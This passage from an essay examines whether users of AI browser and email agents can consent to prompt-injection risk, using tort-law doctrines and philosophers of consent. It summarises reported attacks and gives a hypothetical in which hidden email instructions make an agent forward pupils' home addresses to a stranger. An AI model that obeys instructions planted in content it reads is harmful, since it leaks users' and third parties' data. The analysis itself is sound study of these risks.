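
Dougherty's theory supports part of this. He holds that people who ask for consent have a duty to do what can reasonably be expected of them to put the other person in a good position to decide. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to disclose dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who did so in 2000 without disclosing the radioactivity they knew about would have wronged the patient, whose consent would be invalid. Vendors are like the researcher in 1900 with respect to attacks that no one has invented, but more like the researcher in 2000 once somebody has reported a working attack to them.

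Dougherty adds that the drawbacks of telling people, such as the loss of somebody's privacy or the use of a doctor's time, may limit the duty to tell them. Danger to other users seems at least as good a reason to limit it, so a vendor that keeps quiet about an unfixed attack may be acting properly.

A vendor with a good reason for not mentioning an attack still can't claim that its users knowingly accepted that attack. In the case Dougherty discusses, the medic did nothing wrong by failing to mention paralysis, but the refugee's consent still wasn't valid because the refugee was uninformed. Dougherty thinks the medic should then do whatever is in the refugee's best interests, since leaving someone in a collapsing shelter is dangerous too. A vendor would struggle to justify sorting someone's email on the same grounds.

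For Dougherty, a failure to disclose invalidates consent only if it explains why the person agreed. A user who would have waited for a fix before connecting her inbox can say that silence about Zenity's attack on Claude led her to agree, but a user who would have connected it anyway can't. A vendor could also advise people to disconnect their email for now without revealing how an attack works, so the need for secrecy justifies less silence than it first appears to.

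### When the attacker deceives the agent

A phishing message has to fool its victim, who can notice a misspelt bank name or ring the branch, but a prompt injection has to fool only the agent, and the user may never see it. The Decoder and CyberScoop both noted a difference of this kind. It matters for consent because people who accept the risk of phishing are relying on their own judgement, which they have some experience of, while people who use a browser agent are relying on a judgement they can't observe.

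Dangerous amusements usually give people cues as well. The Flopper, a ride at Coney Island, was a moving belt that made people fall over. A man who broke his kneecap on it sued, and lost in New York's highest court in 1929. Judge Cardozo wrote that visitors were tumbling about on the belt when the man chose to join them. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons, 2002) reports that the ride was rougher than Cardozo's account suggests, with a belt only sixteen inches wide that moved at almost seven miles an hour. But anyone standing beside the ride could see how rough it was, while people deciding whether to use a browser agent can't watch prompt injections succeed against other people's agents.

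People accept some risks they can't see. Airline passengers can't spot a crack in an engine, and a manager who gives an assistant access to her mailbox knows that a clever caller might fool him. These examples suggest that users can agree to bear a loss without any sign of danger, but they give little support to the idea that users excuse the vendor. Passengers depend on the airline to inspect the engine because they can't, which makes the airline's duty heavier.

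OpenAI told Atlas users, "You're always in control", because the agent would ask before many important actions and they could interrupt it at any time. The comparison with phishing would hold if users had that much control, but they can't interrupt an attack they haven't noticed, and most people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed nothing. The same help page also told people to monitor the agent, which makes sense only if the agent's requests for permission aren't enough.

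### Who can judge the risk and who can reduce it

Willison reluctantly objected that users can't be expected to judge the risk of prompt injection well. He understood why people wanted an AI to operate their browser, and he said Anthropic had taken the most risk-aware approach he had seen. But he considered the pilot's attack success rate, even with safeguards on, to be "a catastrophic failure rate".

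That rate has since fallen to zero in Anthropic's own tests, so "catastrophic" no longer fits. The objection about judgement is harder to answer, because the vendor has the test results, private reports from researchers and the power to change the product, while the user has a paragraph or two of warning and can't tell whether the rate would stay at zero under a new kind of attack.

A user may not need to evaluate the risk of prompt injection herself. Few patients can evaluate the evidence for a drug, so they decide whether to trust the doctor. Most users will probably decide in the same way, by whether they trust OpenAI or Anthropic, and that is sensible. But a user who goes ahead because she trusts the vendor to have dealt with the risk has hardly excused the vendor from dealing with it.

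Sugarman explains why American law expects more of companies than of private individuals. A host who warns a guest that a chair has a weak leg has probably done enough, but a hotel generally has to do more than warn. Companies are more likely to change their behaviour to avoid paying damages, they can spread the cost of an injury across their customers, and they expose far more people to the danger because they repeat the same activity.

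He also thinks customers themselves might want this strictness. A person who hears about a very small chance of a very serious harm may disregard it because it seems so small, but if she thought about it properly, she might gladly pay a bit more to remove it. The chance that an attacker will hijack a particular person's agent on a given afternoon is easy to disregard for the same reason.

American courts often hold a company responsible for a danger it had clearly warned about, so Sugarman rejects the opposing view, which Sugarman calls libertarian, as an account of American law. On this view, an effective warning is always enough between people who deal with each other voluntarily, because anyone who disliked the danger could have walked away. The view is simple and takes people's choices seriously, and it may appeal to someone who finds OpenAI's argument from freedom persuasive.

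### Knowing the particular risk

Those courts are applying tort law, which determines when an injured person can get compensation, not whether anyone morally consented. Still, judges have spent more than a century working out what people agree to when they go ahead despite a danger. The main doctrine is called assumption of risk.

*Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), part of an influential summary of American case law by lawyers and judges at the American Law Institute, states that a person who voluntarily assumes a risk of harm from someone's negligent or reckless conduct can't recover damages for that harm. The test is whether that particular person knew, understood and appreciated the risk. In one example, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. One bystander knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show, while another doesn't realise the danger, although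 he should. A stray rocket injures both, but only the first has assumed the risk.

Simons adds that, on the traditional view, the victim also had to know about the specific risk the defendant had created. The man on the Flopper knew that he might fall, and he fell. If the danger had come from inadequate padding that he didn't know about, he would not have assumed that risk.

In *Beroutsos v. Six Flags Theme Park, Inc.* (2000), a New York case, a man said a roller coaster had injured his neck and back. The park replied that a sign had warned him and that its souvenir manual told riders to brace themselves. But the sign was addressed to pregnant women and people with existing neck or back conditions, which didn't include him, and there was no evidence that he had read the manual. The judge left it to a jury to decide which risks he had assumed, and noted that people don't assume concealed risks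 or the risk of intentional misconduct.

A vendor can't show that a given customer has read its launch post. A hijack is also hidden and intentional, which weakens the case for consent. A vendor could fairly answer that the intention is the attacker's, and that a risk is no longer concealed once a warning has described it. The wording of the warning therefore matters. Anthropic's example of the leaked bank statements describes a particular risk about as well as a short text can. OpenAI's page for the cloud browser only mentions prompt injection, which doesn't tell a newcomer what the particular risk is.

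Many American lawyers now think that even this doctrine lets defendants off too easily. The American Law Institute dropped it as a separate defence in 2000, although Simons found that courts in several states, including Georgia and Maryland, still recognised it. Under the newer approach, a court compares both sides' fault, and a victim's carelessness usually reduces the compensation without cancelling it. Illinois Courts' *Assumption of Risk*, a guide to jury instructions, treats assumption of risk as a reason to reduce damages in defective-product cases.

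Simons would let the defence defeat a claim in only two situations. One is when the victim prefers the dangerous conduct, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. The other is when the victim asks for help from someone who could have refused, like a stranded motorist who requests a lift from a drunk driver. Most users of browser agents fit neither situation. They would gladly use an agent that nobody could hijack, and they use the existing ones because those are what vendors sell. People who turn on Claude's "Skip all approvals" mode because the checks annoy them come closer to the passenger. Anthropic's pilot testers come closer to the motorist, because they joined a waitlist and Anthropic could have turned them away.

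### A warning in place of a safer design

American courts have also had to decide whether a clear warning can make up for a dangerous design. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a tyre exploded while Roberto Martinez was mounting it on a rim half an inch too large. A prominent label on the tyre prohibited this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Martinez ignored every instruction on the label, and he thought the tyre would fit because he had just taken one of the same size off that rim.

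The injured man argued that Goodrich, the tyre's maker, should have used a stronger bead, the wired edge that holds a tyre to its rim. He didn't complain about the warning. Competitors had introduced such a bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich began using one in 1991, a year after it made his tyre. The jury held Goodrich solely responsible, and the supreme court let the award of damages for his injuries stand.

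The Texas Supreme Court followed the American Law Institute's newer rules on products. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it has to do that and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. People may not see a warning, may not be paying attention or may not bother to follow it. The court refused to adopt an older rule that let sellers assume customers would read and heed warnings. But when no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally do, and Texas law doesn't make manufacturers destroy a product's usefulness for the sake of safety.

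The rule developed around physical injury and damaged property, so courts may never apply it to a hijack, which usually causes people to lose data or money. It is still helpful as a moral guide. Nobody knows how to build a language model that always tells data from instructions, and a good warning may be the best a vendor can offer against that part of the danger. Other parts look more like the bead, because a safer design can reduce them. Researchers added same-origin protection to BrowserOS and slowed it only slightly, and several commercial products already did not read across origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them.

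Vendors could reply that a research prototype isn't yet a reasonable alternative, and that the more restricted products do less for their users. Both points are reasonable now, but they will be weaker if the protection turns out to work in ordinary use and vendors leave it out for years, as Goodrich did with the stronger bead.

### People who agreed to nothing

An inbox holds a lot of other people's information, such as a friend's medical news or a client's contract, and the senders never saw the vendor's warning. Some attacks also target other people directly, as Zenity's targeted the user's WhatsApp contacts.

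Attacks on shopping agents can also harm people other than the user. In their study of these agents, Wang and colleagues sorted attacks by whether they harmed users, sellers or the shopping platform. Attacks on sellers, which included distorted reviews, malicious cancellations and inflated orders, were the most likely to succeed across 3,168 runs. A planted review might steer the agent towards a product the buyer is happy with, while a competing seller loses the sale. The buyer's consent doesn't cover that loss. The agents ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models, so their success rates are a poor guide to today's products, but a successful attack on a better model would still harm the same parties.

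Sugarman argues that a warned person's choice shouldn't settle the matter, partly because third parties may also be in danger. In his example, a passenger who agrees to ride with a drunk driver can accept the danger to herself, but the driver may also hit a pedestrian.

One reply is that people give up control of an email when they send it. The recipient might forward it or leave a laptop on a train, and nobody asks all their correspondents before switching to a new mail program. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, makes a related argument about engineering and land-use planning. He thinks informed consent suits a patient deciding about her own treatment but works badly for decisions that affect a whole group, because it is hard to identify everyone affected and unrealistic to give each of them a veto. Similarly, a user could not run a spam filter if everyone who had ever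 written to her could veto her software.

Hansson's argument is a good reason not to require consent from everyone whose messages are in the inbox. But then consent can't justify the danger to those people. Whoever creates the danger has to justify it another way, mainly by keeping it small. The user can help by keeping a client's files away from the agent, but the vendor has to do most of the work of limiting the danger, because the correspondents can't protect themselves and the user can't see the attack.

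### One user's inbox

Suppose Nadia handles bookings for a small dance school from her own email account and wants an agent to sort her inbox into folders. Before it starts, she reads a notice that hidden instructions in emails and web pages can make the agent share her data or do things she didn't intend, and that the safeguards won't stop every attack. She decides that a tidy inbox is worth the risk and continues. One of the emails, supposedly about costume prices, contains hidden instructions. The agent forwards a list of pupils' names and home addresses to a stranger, then finishes sorting.

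Nadia is a competent adult, so she has the mental capacity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes in its account of valid consent. The disclosure was also fairly good. She received the notice before she started, and it described how an attack could arrive and what might happen, but not how likely an attack was. A defender would say that the vendor can't disclose what nobody knows. A critic would answer that the vendor may know more than it told her, such as how often its scanners find planted instructions or whether a researcher has reported an email attack that still works.

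Nadia's understanding is harder to assess. She knew that an email could mislead the agent, but she may not have realised that the agent has to read messages from strangers to sort her mail, or that an agent able to file a message may also be able to send one. Dougherty would hold her responsible for not knowing this if the vendor had explained it clearly and she had skipped the explanation, but she read everything the vendor showed her. He says the same of a pedestrian who reads only the word "Warning" on a sign about hazardous waste and takes the shortcut anyway.

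The user's choice was voluntary when she made it, because nobody pressured her and she could have sorted the mail by hand or set up ordinary filters. She had no real opportunity to change her mind afterwards, because the agent kept sorting and gave her no reason to stop it.

The remaining question is what Nadia agreed to. Dougherty discusses a person who agrees to a surprise and then gets punched. The punch is a surprise, but the person can fairly complain that they had nothing like that in mind. A critic could say that forwarding the list likewise fits the notice's phrase "things she didn't intend" but is nothing like what Nadia had in mind. The defender has a good answer, which is that Nadia could accept the risk of the forwarding without authorising it, just as a cyclist accepts the risk that a car will hit her without giving any driver permission to do so.

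A careful defender would admit that Nadia couldn't consent for her pupils, and that the notice wouldn't excuse a vendor that had left out an easy safeguard, such as asking before the agent emails an unfamiliar address. She wasn't tricked into using the agent, though, as a careful critic would admit, and some people would take the same risk even if they knew far more about it.

The defender and the critic would still disagree about whether she accepted her own share of the loss, such as the hours on the phone to parents and perhaps some lost bookings. The defender thinks it is enough that she knew what kind of thing could go wrong and that it could be serious. The critic thinks a person hasn't weighed a danger if they can't tell whether the odds are one in a hundred or one in a million. Data on how often such attacks happen could bring the two closer to agreement.

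Data alone wouldn't resolve the defender and the critic's disagreement about the vendor. Suppose the vendor had used every available safeguard and the attack still got through. The defender would blame only the attacker and compare the vendor to a maker of convertibles. Sugarman notes that society is content to have convertibles on sale, although a metal roof would save some people from injury. The critic would say that the vendor didn't have to offer to sort people's email with a model that strangers can command, and that it could have waited.
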